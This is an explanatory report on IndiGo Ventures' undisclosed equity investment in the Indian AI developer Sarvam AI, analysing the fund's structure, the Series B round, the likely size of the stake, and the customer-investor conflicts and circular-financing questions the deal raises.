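# IndiGo Ventures' investment in Sarvam AI

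## The announcement and the two companies

IndiGo Ventures, the venture capital arm of India's largest airline, IndiGo, announced an equity investment in Sarvam AI, an Indian developer of AI models, on 28 August 2026. It did not disclose the sum. The deal is an example of corporate venture capital, in which an operating company invests in start-ups, usually hoping to benefit its own business as well as earn a financial return. IndiGo and Sarvam were already working together on AI for customer service, staff and flight operations.

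### The wording of the announcement

The news came out on a Friday afternoon, and the first reports stayed close to the press release. Telangana Today's *IndiGo Ventures invests in Sarvam as part of Series B funding round* (2026) reports that IndiGo Ventures "announced its investment in Sarvam, India's full-stack sovereign AI company". A Series B is a start-up's second large round of venture funding, in which it issues new shares to investors, usually to pay for growth once it has something to sell. Sarvam had announced the first part of its round in June. Infrastructure Today's *IndiGo Ventures Backs Sarvam to Drive AI in Aviation* lists IndiGo Ventures as an investor in the latest part, along with the chip maker Nvidia and the investment firms Gaja Capital and Glade Brook Capital.

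IndiGo presented the investment and the joint work as already under way or complete. According to the release, the joint work was meant to "enhance customer experience, empower employees and streamline complex operational workflows", which could cover anything from a chatbot to a tool for crew rosters. The companies did not say when the work began.

Reporters differed on whether the investment was complete. Business Standard's *IndiGo Ventures invests in AI firm Sarvam as part of Series B* (2026) and IANS's *IndiGo Ventures invests in Sarvam AI's Series B round* (2026) both use the words "has invested", while The Pioneer's *IndiGo to invest in Sarvam to boost AI use in aviation* (2026) uses "will invest". The release uses the noun "investment", which could refer to an agreement to buy shares or to shares already paid for. Venture Intelligence's *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension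 led by NVIDIA* supports "has invested", because it lists IndiGo Ventures among the investors from whom Sarvam "has raised" the money. Neither company appears to have published the date of payment.

The release describes modest plans. IndiGo and Sarvam will continue to "develop and evaluate applications" for customers, employees and airline operations, with "the ability to expand successful use cases" across the airline's network. Applications may still fail evaluation, and the companies have not committed to expanding those that succeed. The Indian news agency ANI used stronger language in a report published by Times of Oman as *IndiGo Ventures backs sovereign AI firm Sarvam in Series B funding round* (2026). It wrote that the partnership aims to link Sarvam's technology "directly to live airline operations", and that the companies had earlier collaborated "to deploy" AI across IndiGo's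 network. The release does not make clear whether any Sarvam system was in regular use at IndiGo in August 2026.

The companies left out much of the information needed to judge the deal. IndiGo did not disclose the amount it invested or the size of its stake. It also published no commercial terms, such as what it pays Sarvam for the technology, for how long, or whether Sarvam may sell the same systems to a rival airline. The companies did not identify the models they were using or report any measured results, such as the number of calls a system had answered or the staff hours it had saved. Venture deals commonly leave the price undisclosed. The lack of results is a more serious gap, because the joint work came before the investment and could have produced some figures by August.

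Neetan Chopra, IndiGo's chief digital and information officer, explained the deal as a way for the airline to gain access to technology. He said AI is "fast becoming a foundational capability for the aviation industry" and is changing customer experience, staff productivity and how airlines make operational decisions. He said Sarvam offers capabilities "built in India" and suited to the Indian market, which IndiGo can combine with its own expertise and scale.

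Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, focused more on the airline as a setting for Sarvam's work. Kumar said that aviation combines "millions of customer interactions with complex, time-sensitive operations", and that IndiGo knows enough to identify where AI would be worthwhile. The two companies could then build systems "useful in production", meaning in daily use, and "a stronger template for enterprise AI in India". Kumar was presumably also thinking of reusing that template with Sarvam's other large customers. In the published quotations, neither executive mentioned a financial return on the shares.

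The release describes Sarvam's side of the partnership as "AI models, voice and agentic systems". The models include language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and which can therefore answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent (hence "agentic") is a language model connected to software tools, so it can take actions such as changing a booking. A voice agent is an AI agent that listens and speaks, usually over the telephone. For an airline, an agent carries more risk than a model alone, because it may cancel the wrong ticket if it misunderstands a request, rather than just misinform a passenger about the baggage allowance.

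### IndiGo

IndiGo is the airline of InterGlobe Aviation Limited, which is listed on both of India's main stock exchanges. The airline had one aircraft when it first flew on 4 August 2006, from Delhi to Imphal via Guwahati, according to its anniversary release, which ThePrint published in August 2026.

InterGlobe Aviation's *Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report (BRSR) FY 2026* (2026), a company filing that covers the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, has the fullest recent figures. The fleet had grown to 441 aircraft, including wet leases, which are aircraft hired together with their crews. IndiGo carried 123 million passengers in the year, or about 337,000 a day, to 142 destinations. It had 45,051 employees at the end of March 2026, of whom 41,907 were permanent. That figure excludes subsidiaries such as Agile Airport Services, so the total workforce supporting the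 airline is larger. The airline has offices or operations at 97 locations in India and 45 abroad, which lends some support to the release's description of a large, distributed workforce.

In the same filing, InterGlobe Aviation recorded 44,729 customer complaints for the year, up from 1,803 the year before, and gave no reason alongside the figures. A change in how the company counts complaints could explain part of the increase, so the figures are a poor measure of how much service worsened, but they do show the volume of correspondence the airline now has to handle. It reported no complaints pending at the end of either year.

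The market share figures here come from the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), India's aviation regulator. IndiGo carried 66.2% of domestic passengers in October 2026, according to *Akasa Air flies its best month ever while India's domestic market shrinks* (Joshi, 2026). Its share was 65% in August and 65.4% in September, according to *India's domestic air passenger traffic falls 6.5 pc in September* (IANS, 2026). Air India and its low-cost arm, the only other large group, together had 24.5% in October.

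IndiGo's share of domestic passengers rose between October 2025 and October 2026 because its traffic fell by 4.2% while the whole market fell by 5.7%. Joshi calculates that 2026 will be the first year since 2012, excluding the pandemic, in which Indian domestic traffic falls, unless November and December make up a shortfall of 1.8 million passengers. IndiGo was also the most punctual airline in October, with 86.5% of its flights on time at the ten airports that the regulator tracks. About one in seven of its flights there was still late, and a large part of passengers' calls to airlines are about late flights.

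The airline's finances are also under strain. IANS's *IndiGo Q2 results* (2026) reports that InterGlobe Aviation lost ₹1,879 crore on revenue of ₹23,364 crore in the July to September quarter of 2026. (A crore is ten million, so the loss was ₹18.79 billion.) Revenue was up about 26% from a year earlier, and the loss had narrowed. The chief executive, Willie Walsh, blamed a seasonally weak quarter, very high fuel prices and geopolitical disruption, and listed "rigorous cost discipline" among the airline's priorities. Cheaper customer service and faster office work would suit an airline in that position, but neither Chopra nor the release cited cost-cutting as a reason for the deal.

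The investment is small for InterGlobe Aviation, whatever the exact sum. According to Business Standard, the whole fund from which IndiGo Ventures invests has a target of ₹600 crore. That is about 0.7% of InterGlobe Aviation's turnover for the last financial year, which was ₹84,962 crore. If the partnership ever clearly affects the airline's results, it will probably be through working software rather than the value of the Sarvam shares.

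### Sarvam

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in Bengaluru in July 2023. The name means "all" in Sanskrit, and the founders often told audiences that they wanted to build generative AI "that a billion Indians can use" (Bera, 2025). By April 2025, the Indian government had chosen Sarvam to build what it intended as the country's first sovereign foundational model, a large general-purpose model that can serve as the base for many products.

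Sarvam has since raised $234 million of a planned $300 million at a post-money valuation of $1.5 billion, according to its *Announcing Series B* (2026), dated 15 June. A post-money valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the price of its new shares, including the money it has just raised. If a start-up sells $10 million of new shares at a post-money valuation of $100 million, the buyers own a tenth of it, and the business without their cash is valued at $90 million. Sarvam's valuation is based on what a few investors agreed to pay for one batch of shares, so there is much less evidence behind it than behind the stock-market value of a company like InterGlobe Aviation.

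Sarvam's shareholders include another operating company besides IndiGo, the Indian IT services firm HCLTech. It put in $150 million, half of the planned round, as the lead strategic investor, according to New Kerala's *Sarvam raises $234 million Series B at $1.5 billion valuation* (2026).

Sarvam's products deal with speech and documents as well as text. An explainer from the Indian government's press office, PIB, describes three of its models:

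- Bulbul turns text into speech, in 11 Indian languages and 39 voices.
- Saaras turns speech into text. It covers all 22 of the languages that the Indian constitution lists, and it handles telephone-quality audio and speech in which people mix languages.
- Vision reads documents in Indian languages, including handwriting and pages with more than one script.

Saaras has the most obvious use for an airline, because passengers phone call centres over ordinary telephone lines and many switch between English and another language within a sentence. The government's description lists the model's features but does not state how accurately it transcribes speech.

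The company sells to businesses, software developers and government. Its models handle more than 2 million interactions a day, and New Kerala also reports 10 million API calls, which are requests from other organisations' software. New Kerala lists insurance, land records and agriculture as fields of use. These are Sarvam's own figures, and an "interaction" may be anything from a long telephone conversation to a single question. IBM (2026) and Sarvam announced a collaboration on 31 July, four weeks before the IndiGo news, that also targets government and tightly regulated industries.

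The same phrase, "India's full-stack sovereign AI company", appears in Sarvam's funding announcement, the IBM release and the reports of the IndiGo deal, so it is best read as the company's description of itself. Full-stack means that Sarvam builds at every level, from computing infrastructure to models to the finished products that customers use. The infrastructure is used both to train models and to run them once trained, which is called inference. By this account, an airline could buy a complete voice agent from Sarvam, whereas another supplier might offer only a model and leave the airline to build the rest.

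Sovereign AI is AI whose models, data and computing a country means to keep under its own control. When Sarvam launched its chat app, Indus, it argued that a country is truly sovereign in AI only if it builds every layer of the technology itself, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models*. Chopra's "built in India" appeals to a less demanding version of the same idea, since a model can be Indian in its design and training but run on chips from abroad. Sarvam already lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone at once when Indus came out, so it released the app gradually and warned that some users might have to join a waiting list.

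## The fund, the round and the likely size of the stake

IndiGo Ventures probably owns less than 1% of Sarvam. Neither company has published the figure, but a larger stake is unlikely given the size of the fund, SEBI's limit on how much such a fund can put into one company, and the records of Sarvam's August share issue.

### The fund

InterGlobe Aviation's board approved a venture capital division on 4 September 2023, according to Bizz Buzz's *IndiGo board approves to set up VC division* (2023). An airline official said the division would focus on early-stage companies in aviation and related consumer businesses such as travel and hospitality. The article also mentions ₹30 crore for a new company in Gujarat's international finance zone, but that money was probably for IndiGo's aircraft-leasing subsidiary, which operates from there, and not for the venture fund.

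The division was set up as an Alternative Investment Fund (AIF), the Indian legal form for a privately pooled investment fund. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates AIFs, registered it on 2 August 2024, according to InterGlobe Aviation's *Report of the Board of Directors* for the year to March 2025. SEBI divides AIFs into three categories. Category I funds invest in areas the government wants to encourage, including start-ups, and Category III funds trade actively, often with borrowed money. IndiGo's fund is in Category II, which includes most other private funds and bars them from borrowing except for short-term needs. It is therefore not subject to the rule that Category I venture capital funds must keep most of their money in start-ups.

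The airline invests in start-ups through several legal entities. InterGlobe Aviation and its ground-handling subsidiary, Agile Airport Services, are the only partners in InterGlobe Aviation Ventures LLP. This firm controls and manages a trust, which runs the scheme that makes the investments, IndiGo Ventures Fund – I. The airline group therefore chooses the start-ups, even if outsiders supply some of the money.

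The airline group supplied at least the first ₹300 crore. In a stock-exchange filing of 25 October 2024, InterGlobe Aviation (2024) disclosed that its board had approved an investment of up to ₹295 crore and that the LLP would add ₹5 crore as the fund's sponsor. Together, these equalled the fund's target at the time. The manager also had a "green shoe", an option to accept up to ₹300 crore more. The ₹600 crore that IndiGo usually quotes includes the full amount of that option.

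IndiGo announced in July 2025 that the fund had reached its first close at ₹450 crore. A first close is when a fund accepts its first investors and can begin work while still seeking others. The amount was three-quarters of ₹600 crore and one and a half times the original target. Investors in such a fund promise money and pay it in when the manager asks, so the fund did not yet hold the full ₹450 crore. The airline expected to pay its own part in instalments over three to four years.

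IndiGo did not name the source of the other ₹150 crore. The 2024 filing left open the possibility that companies belonging to the airline's promoters (the Indian term for founding or controlling shareholders) would invest later. InterGlobe Aviation could also have raised its own commitment with its board's approval. If the airline group stayed at ₹300 crore, it supplied two-thirds of the fund, and its share of any gain or loss on Sarvam is also two-thirds, before fees.

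In October 2024 IndiGo expected the fund to begin investing by March 2025, but the first close came on 1 July. Eight days later IndiGo announced the first investment, an undisclosed sum in Jeh Aerospace, a Hyderabad manufacturer of aircraft engine parts and precision tools. Jeh had a team of 100 and had signed long-term contracts worth $100 million.

In January 2026 the fund put ₹10 crore into Sarla Aviation, according to Entrepreneur India's *IndiGo Acquires Stake in Sarla Aviation for INR 10 Cr* (2026). Sarla is developing a six-passenger electric air taxi, which it hopes to launch in Bengaluru by 2028. IndiGo's earlier non-binding partnership with the American air taxi company Archer Aviation stalled because of delays.

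The fund had made three investments by 31 March 2026, according to the annual directors' report of InterGlobe Aviation (2026), which does not name them. The third was presumably Escape Plan, a start-up that sells luggage and other travel goods.

### Whether Sarvam fits the fund's mandate

According to the 2024 filing, the fund would "primarily invest" in start-ups at the pre-Series A, Series A and Series B stages, with a focus on aviation and allied sectors. Jeh, Sarla and Escape Plan all have an obvious connection with flying or travel, but Sarvam's is less obvious.

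Sarvam nominally counts as an early-stage company, since IndiGo Ventures joined its Series B, but it is an unusual example. Investors valued it at $1.5 billion, whereas Sarla had raised $10 million in a round the year before IndiGo invested. Sarvam's accounts do look like those of a young business. Venture Intelligence puts its operating income for the year to March 2025 at about ₹2 crore and its net loss at about ₹102 crore. Those figures are old for a company growing this quickly (Sarvam said in June 2026 that use of its conversational platform had doubled in two months), but they suggest that investors were paying far more for future sales than for existing ones.

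Sarvam's sector fits the fund's remit less closely. In its funding announcement, Sarvam named banking, insurance, government technology and defence as its main markets, and did not mention aviation. But IndiGo described the remit more broadly when it announced SEBI's approval in October 2024, writing of start-ups that could change "the future of aviation and beyond", including consumer companies with "a touchpoint in the passenger journey". A voice agent that answers a passenger's call would be such a touchpoint, although Sarvam's customer would be the airline, not the passenger.

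The July 2025 release offers a better justification because it emphasizes "long-term strategic alignment". By that standard, the fund can back a company in any industry as long as IndiGo has a use for its product. Almost any supplier of business software could qualify, so the stated focus on aviation does little to limit the fund. The binding limits are probably in its private placement memorandum, which sets out the fund's terms for investors. Managers rarely publish these memorandums.

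Because the shares were new, IndiGo's money went to Sarvam itself. Sarvam planned to spend the proceeds of the round on computing capacity, work with customers, and its next large model, meant for AI agents, coding and cybersecurity. The money was not tied to aviation, and some of this spending would benefit a bank or an insurer as well as an airline.

### The Series B round

Sarvam raised the money in two steps, the first of which was the $234 million close announced in June 2026. VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026) converts this to ₹2,210 crore. The investors were HCLTech, the American venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, and the existing shareholders Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners.

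Before the deal, Outlook Business cited a report by the news site Moneycontrol that HCLTech planned to provide $150 million of the $300 million and Bessemer $50 million. The remaining $100 million would come from Nvidia, Prosperity7, Activate, Glade Brook and others, including existing shareholders. If Bessemer kept to that plan, existing shareholders supplied about $34 million of the first close. IndiGo Ventures was not on the list. It may have joined late, or Moneycontrol's sources may have thought it too small to mention.

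The second step, an extension of about $74 million, became public in early August. The best evidence on the price is Sarvam's filing with the Registrar of Companies, the government office that keeps company records. *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company resolved to issue 20,244 Series B preference shares and seven equity shares at ₹344,570 each. The article, updated on 5 August, lists IndiGo Ventures among the investors, 23 days before IndiGo announced the deal.

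Gaja Capital, another investor in the extension, invested on 4 August, according to Business Standard's *Gaja Capital's next bet is India's AI stack* (2026). IndiGo Ventures was buying shares in the same issue and may well have paid at about the same time, in which case the purchase was already complete when IndiGo announced it.

If a start-up is sold or closes, preference shareholders normally get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. They can usually convert to ordinary shares instead when that would pay more. For example, if IndiGo Ventures paid ₹50 crore for 0.35% of Sarvam and a buyer later took over the whole company for ₹5,000 crore, about a third of its August valuation, the fund would receive about ₹17 crore as an ordinary shareholder. With preference shares on the usual terms, it would recover its ₹50 crore, provided the price also covered every investor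 with an equal or better claim. Sarvam has not published the terms of its preference shares.

Because of this protection, Sarvam's post-money valuation probably overstates what the whole company would sell for. It applies the price of the new preference shares to every share, including ordinary shares that lack the same claim. The seven equity shares are probably a formality, since investors in Indian start-ups often buy a few alongside their preference shares so that they can vote at general meetings from the start.

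Published totals for the round differ, mostly for minor reasons. The two steps add up to $308 million, slightly more than the $300 million Sarvam had planned. Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026) nevertheless describes the extension as completing the $300 million round. Bar & Bench's *Trilegal, TT&A, Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas act on Sarvam AI* (2026) reported the full $300 million as raised in June, when Sarvam had announced only the first close. Some outlets give the extension as $75 million because of rounding and exchange rates.

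Totals for Sarvam's funding since its founding differ because they include different amounts for its earlier rounds. Kanchwala's figure of nearly $349 million implies that Sarvam had raised about $41 million before 2026. Venture Intelligence's count of about $288 million before the extension implies about $54 million for the same period.

The data company Tracxn counts two payments in 2026, of $255 million and $90 million, according to *Sarvam Leads Indic AI Funding with $345 Million in 2026, Tracxn Reveals* (Das, 2026). The first is 9% above Sarvam's own number and the second about 22% above the number in the August reports, so a different exchange rate cannot explain both. Tracxn may have included money that the other sources missed. The company filing is a safer basis for an estimate because it gives both a number of shares and a price.

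HCLTech's stake is a check on that price. Bar & Bench put it at 10.46% after the first close. Paying $150 million for 10.46% implies a company worth about $1.43 billion, and adding the $74 million extension brings that to $1.51 billion, the valuation reported in August. Sarvam's June figure of $1.5 billion therefore seems to have included money it still had to raise. The calculation also implies that the August investors paid about the same price per share as HCLTech. The filing shows a single issue price for all of them, so IndiGo Ventures apparently got no discount for being a customer.

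### The size of the stake

The 20,251 new shares cost ₹344,570 each, or ₹698 crore in total. Kanchwala gives Sarvam's post-money valuation as ₹14,342 crore, so the investors in the extension together bought 4.87% of the company. The amounts that three of them invested are public.

| Investor in the extension | Amount (₹ crore) | Share of Sarvam |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 238 | 1.66% |
| Glade Brook Capital | 190 | 1.33% |
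| Gaja Capital | about 95 | about 0.66% |
| IndiGo Ventures and all others | about 175 | about 1.2% |
| Total | 698 | 4.87% |

IndiGo Ventures shared the last ₹175 crore with at least five others. Kanchwala names three people, Sanjay Kalra, Vrijesh Agarwal and Jyotika Kapoor, and two trusts, AL Trust and KJ Trust. Agarwal and the trusts were part of a group of angel investors and family offices. Entrepreneur India also names Activate, an investment firm. Its founder, Aakrit Vaish, called this Activate's largest commitment to any company and said it had brought in several of its own investors and some family offices. Some of the people and trusts in the filing may therefore be investors Activate brought in, listed under their own names. Either way, IndiGo Ventures is unlikely to have taken most of the ₹175 crore.

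SEBI's rules set a lower ceiling, because they have long limited a Category II fund to investing 25% of its "investable funds" in any one company. With commitments of ₹450 crore, the fund could invest at most about ₹112 crore, or 0.8% of Sarvam. If it had reached its full ₹600 crore by August 2026, the ceiling would be ₹150 crore, or 1.05%. The lower figure is the better guide because IndiGo does not appear to have announced a further close.

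The actual limit is even lower, because SEBI's reporting form for fund managers calculates investable funds as total commitments minus the fund's estimated lifetime expenses. The LLP that manages IndiGo's fund had income of about ₹4.2 crore in the year to March 2026, most of it presumably fees for the nine months after the first close. If the fund paid fees at that rate for eight years (an assumption, since its lifetime is not public), the total would be about ₹45 crore. The fund could then invest at most about ₹101 crore in Sarvam, for a stake of about 0.7%.

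A fund would rarely invest up to its limit of a quarter of its capital in one company, because most start-ups fail or return little. IndiGo Ventures' only other investment of known size is ₹10 crore in Sarla. The same sum would have bought 290 Sarvam shares, or 0.07% of the company. But Sarla was a much smaller business, and a fund would normally invest more in a $1.5 billion company in which its parent had a commercial interest.

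The order in which press reports name the investors is a further, weak clue to the size of the stake. Kanchwala and Venture Intelligence both list Nvidia, Glade Brook, Gaja and then IndiGo Ventures, followed by the individuals. The first three are in descending order of amount invested. If the order holds for the fourth, IndiGo Ventures paid less than Gaja's ₹95 crore. A reasonable guess is between ₹20 crore and ₹60 crore, which would be 0.14% to 0.42% of Sarvam, but the published reports don't rule out a figure outside that range. The exact number should be in the return of allotment, the form in which an Indian company records who received new shares, which Sarvam files under its legal name, Axonwise Private Limited.

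A stake of this size carries almost no voting power. IndiGo Ventures could hold at most 0.8%, while HCLTech has 9.95% after the extension. The founders own 38.44%, which Kanchwala calls a majority interest, though it is less than half. Their stake is enough to block a special resolution, which Indian company law requires for major changes and which needs three-quarters of the votes cast. Small investors sometimes negotiate other rights, such as regular access to a company's accounts, but neither IndiGo nor Sarvam has mentioned any.

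IndiGo Ventures' percentage stake will also shrink if Sarvam issues more shares, whether to new investors or to the government in return for its support. The extension cut HCLTech's holding by about a twentieth in two months. Sarvam has said it is building a model with more than a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which requires expensive computing. Unless Sarvam can pay for this from sales, it will have to raise more money, and IndiGo Ventures would then have to buy more shares to keep its percentage.

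## An investor that is also a customer

IndiGo could have used Sarvam's technology without owning any of its shares. Sarvam's customers include the insurers SBI Life and LIC, the lenders IDFC and Tata Capital, and the payments company CRED, according to the lead investor's stock-exchange filing, HCLTech's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026). None of these five companies is a reported investor in the Series B. An airline can get most of what it wants from a supplier through a contract. Owning shares also lets it benefit from the supplier's growth, but IndiGo's stake is very small.

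### What the shares can secure

If IndiGo Ventures holds 0.3% of Sarvam, which is within the likely range, and Sarvam's value rises fivefold, a stake bought for about ₹43 crore would be worth about ₹215 crore, ignoring dilution by later share issues. If the airline group supplied two-thirds of the fund, its share of the gain would be about ₹115 crore before fees, which is what InterGlobe Aviation takes in as revenue in half a day.

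IndiGo would have to negotiate early access to a new speech model in its service contract, because shares carry no right to use a company's software. Reserved computing capacity may be worth more to the airline, since Sarvam has run short of it before and passengers tend to call all at once when flights are disrupted. The contract could also cap prices, set minimum service standards and limit what Sarvam may do with recordings of passengers.

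IndiGo has too few votes to influence Sarvam's product plans as a shareholder, so its influence depends on what it pays as a customer and what it knows about running an airline. IANS reported that the companies see the partnership as a "long-term platform" for innovation at the airline, with IndiGo supplying real tasks. If Sarvam's engineers spend months on those tasks, IndiGo's needs will affect what they build.

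A better economic argument for the shares is that IndiGo will help build a product Sarvam can sell to others. The airline's staff will have to explain how they rebook passengers or answer questions about refunds, and they will correct the system's mistakes. Kumar hopes to turn the result into a template for other companies. It would be hard to write a contract that pays IndiGo for this knowledge, because nobody can tell in advance which parts will sell. Shares return some of the value automatically. But the fund's 0.3% stake would gain only ₹30,000 for every ₹1 crore that the template added to Sarvam's value, so a discount on the service would probably be worth more to IndiGo.

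The other benefits are harder to value. Shareholders receive a company's annual accounts, which help an airline judge whether a loss-making supplier will survive. The investment may also bring IndiGo's managers closer to Sarvam's founders and make it easier to get time and money for joint work inside a large airline. These seem the most plausible reasons for buying such a small stake, although neither company has given them.

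### How much IndiGo matters to Sarvam

All five customers in HCLTech's filing are financial companies. IndiGo would give Sarvam a well-known customer in another industry, whose name helps to persuade other buyers. It would also give Sarvam different problems to solve. Sarvam's voice agents have run a policy-renewal campaign covering 45 million people for an insurer. An agent that fails to reach someone about a renewal can usually try again the next day, but a passenger whose flight leaves in two hours needs the right answer on the first call.

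Sarvam had no revenue in the year to March 2024, ₹1.50 crore the next year and an unaudited ₹45.10 crore in the year to March 2026, according to HCLTech. Revenue grew thirtyfold in the latest year, but the August valuation was still about 318 times that year's total. A contract worth ₹10 crore a year would have made up 22% of Sarvam's revenue in the year to March 2026.

IndiGo may be paying much less than that. When Sarvam launched its voice agents in 2024, it advertised prices starting at ₹1 a minute. If one in twenty of IndiGo's 123 million annual passengers spoke to an agent for three minutes at that price, the airline would pay about ₹1.8 crore a year, or 4% of Sarvam's latest annual revenue. Connecting the agents to the booking system and building tools for staff would cost more, so this is a rough minimum for an airline-wide service, though a small trial would bring in less.

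The same assumptions give about 17,000 calls a day, under 1% of the 2 million daily interactions that Sarvam reports. Some of Sarvam's existing customers are far larger. SBI Life is introducing Samvaad, Sarvam's conversational platform, for 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). IndiGo is therefore more useful to Sarvam for the kind of work it offers than for the amount.

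### Conflicts of interest

Owning part of a supplier can make a company slower to switch to a better one. IndiGo's stake is so small that the money at risk should hardly affect its choice. The greater danger is that managers who have publicly praised Sarvam will not want to admit that another product works better.

Research on takeovers suggests that companies misjudge start-ups they have already backed. *Corporate Venture Capital and the Returns to Acquiring Portfolio Companies* (Benson and Ziedonis, 2010) studied 61 leading corporate investors between 1987 and 2003. About one in five of the start-ups they acquired came from their own venture portfolios. Those purchases reduced the value of the acquirers' shares on average, while their purchases of other start-ups increased it. Benson and Ziedonis suspected overconfidence, or poor incentives for the managers of the venture programmes. Choosing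 a voice agent is a much smaller decision than buying a company, but a manager could make the same mistake.

IndiGo could reduce the risk by having people with no role in the fund test Sarvam's systems against competing ones. It has not disclosed whether it does this. Alternatives include ChatGPT, which had 330 million monthly users in India in May 2026, and Google's Gemini, which had 229 million, according to figures Dhruvaraj cites. Their makers have far more money and computing power than Sarvam, though popularity with consumers doesn't show which model would handle an airline's calls best.

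Other airlines may also hesitate to buy from a company that IndiGo partly owns, because details of their fares, passengers or operating problems might reach their largest competitor. A holding below 1% gives IndiGo no right to see another customer's data, and a contract could forbid Sarvam to share it, but a cautious airline might still prefer a supplier with no ties to IndiGo. The loss to Sarvam would be small because IndiGo already carries about two-thirds of India's domestic passengers and Sarvam's main markets are outside aviation.

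### Circular financing

Critics of the AI industry also argue that some of its sales are circular, because a company invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the investor's products.

Suppose a chip maker invests ₹100 crore in a start-up, which spends ₹80 crore of it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports ₹80 crore of sales and the start-up reports a funding round, yet neither has received money from an outside customer. If the start-up later finds its own customers, the investment was a sensible way to help it start, but if it fails, the chip maker has given away its chips and ₹20 crore in cash.

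In the best-known case, Nvidia and OpenAI announced an agreement in principle in September 2025 for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. In a similar arrangement in the late 1990s, the American equipment maker Lucent lent young telephone companies money to buy its equipment, and it took heavy losses when many of them failed.

IndiGo's investment does not fit this pattern. The airline buys from Sarvam and sells it nothing important, so the money it invests cannot come back as sales. An investor that is also a customer could still inflate the start-up's revenue and valuation by buying more than it needs.

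An investor's temptation to buy from Sarvam to raise the value of its own stake depends heavily on the size of that stake. If investors kept valuing Sarvam at 318 times its revenue, as in August, an extra ₹1 crore of purchases would add ₹318 crore to its value. A 0.3% stake would gain about ₹0.95 crore, less than the ₹1 crore spent, while HCLTech's stake of about 10% would gain about ₹32 crore. Investors do not value companies so mechanically, and Sarvam's revenue has probably grown a good deal since March, which would make the true multiple lower. There is no sign that HCLTech has bought anything for this reason, but the share of sales that comes from shareholders matters to anyone valuing Sarvam by its sales.

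Sarvam's accounts may not provide that figure. Indian accounting standards require a company to disclose its dealings with related parties, which include investors with significant influence over it. The standards presume that an investor with 20% of the votes has such influence, and HCLTech holds about half that. Below 20%, whether an investor has significant influence depends on other evidence, such as a board seat.

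### HCLTech and Nvidia

HCLTech has much more at stake than IndiGo, because it plans to build products with Sarvam and sell them to its own clients. Its chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, explained the plan in July on the *HCL Technologies Limited Q1 FY'27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). He expects large companies to run small language models on private systems, trained further on their own data, and to reach the largest outside models through a gateway that removes sensitive details and controls costs. HCLTech wants Sarvam to help make the small models, and it expects the partnership to open up the Indian market for sovereign AI.

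Dina (2026), in *Sarvam is India's newest AI unicorn after a $234m round*, gives a similar explanation. HCLTech's clients include banks, insurers and governments, some of which are nervous about sending sensitive data through American cloud services. HCLTech can offer these clients a model under Indian control.

HCLTech can still work with other companies' models after investing in Sarvam. It has a business unit for Google's Gemini and works with Amazon's cloud division. It has also announced a unit for Anthropic's models, according to the list of press releases that accompanies HCLTech's *Sarvam raises $234 million in first close of $300 million Series B* (2026). If a client prefers another model, HCLTech can earn fees for installing it. IndiGo can also use other models unless its contract with Sarvam prevents it.

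Money could flow in both directions between HCLTech and Sarvam. HCLTech could double Sarvam's last reported annual revenue by buying services from it worth 3% of the ₹1,427 crore it invested. Vijayakumar told investors that HCLTech plans to invest up to ₹3,500 crore in AI data centres and wants clients to commit to using them from the first day. In the same month, the Odisha state government signed two memoranda of understanding with HCLTech and Sarvam, according to PTI's *HCL, Sarvam AI To Set Up Data Centre, Global Delivery Centre* (2026). They cover a data centre and an office for serving clients worldwide, with more than ₹15,000 crore of proposed investment over five years, though such memoranda usually do not oblige anyone to build. If Sarvam later rents computing from HCLTech, some of HCLTech's investment will return to HCLTech as rent.

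Nvidia is the investor closest to the chip maker in the example. Kanchwala describes Sarvam as the first Indian company to have Nvidia as a strategic investor. Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000, according to Dhruvaraj. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, another 8,000 would cost $240 million to $320 million, and Nvidia's investment of about $25 million would cover about a tenth of that at most.

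Sarvam would therefore need other funding for most of the chips, so Nvidia's investment alone could not create much of the demand. Sarvam may also rent chips that somebody else has already bought, and then Nvidia would gain only if the owner had to order more. Nvidia has a broader reason to help such companies, because more chips will be needed if many countries train their own models instead of sharing a few American ones. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August 2025 that sovereign AI would bring the company more than $20 billion in revenue that financial year.

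Gaja Capital, which has no known trade with Sarvam, paid the same price per share as the investors with business ties to Sarvam. Gaja's chief executive, Gopal Jain, told Business Standard that investors should respond to high AI valuations with "discipline, not abstinence". The equal price is some evidence that the investors with ties did not overpay to support a partner, though Gaja may have judged Sarvam more valuable because they were involved.

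### Studies of corporate investors

Defenders of these investments reply that shared ownership helps a buyer and a supplier work together. Once IndiGo has connected Sarvam's agents to its booking system and trained staff to use them, leaving will be expensive, so Sarvam could raise its prices. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A customer that owns part of the supplier gets some of the higher price back, and a supplier may treat a shareholder more carefully.

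In *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006) examined more than 10,000 relationships between customers and suppliers to see whether the customer owned shares in the supplier. Customers were more likely to own shares where a complete contract was hard to write and where the supplier had difficulty raising money elsewhere. Relationships with shared ownership also lasted significantly longer, which may be partly because customers buy shares in suppliers they already expect to keep.

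Sarvam meets only one of the two conditions. Contracts for unfinished technology are hard to write, but Sarvam raised slightly more than it had sought and did not need IndiGo's money. If Sarvam overcharged the airline by ₹1 crore, IndiGo would recover at most ₹30,000 through a 0.3% stake. Any protection IndiGo gets as a shareholder will have to come from goodwill.

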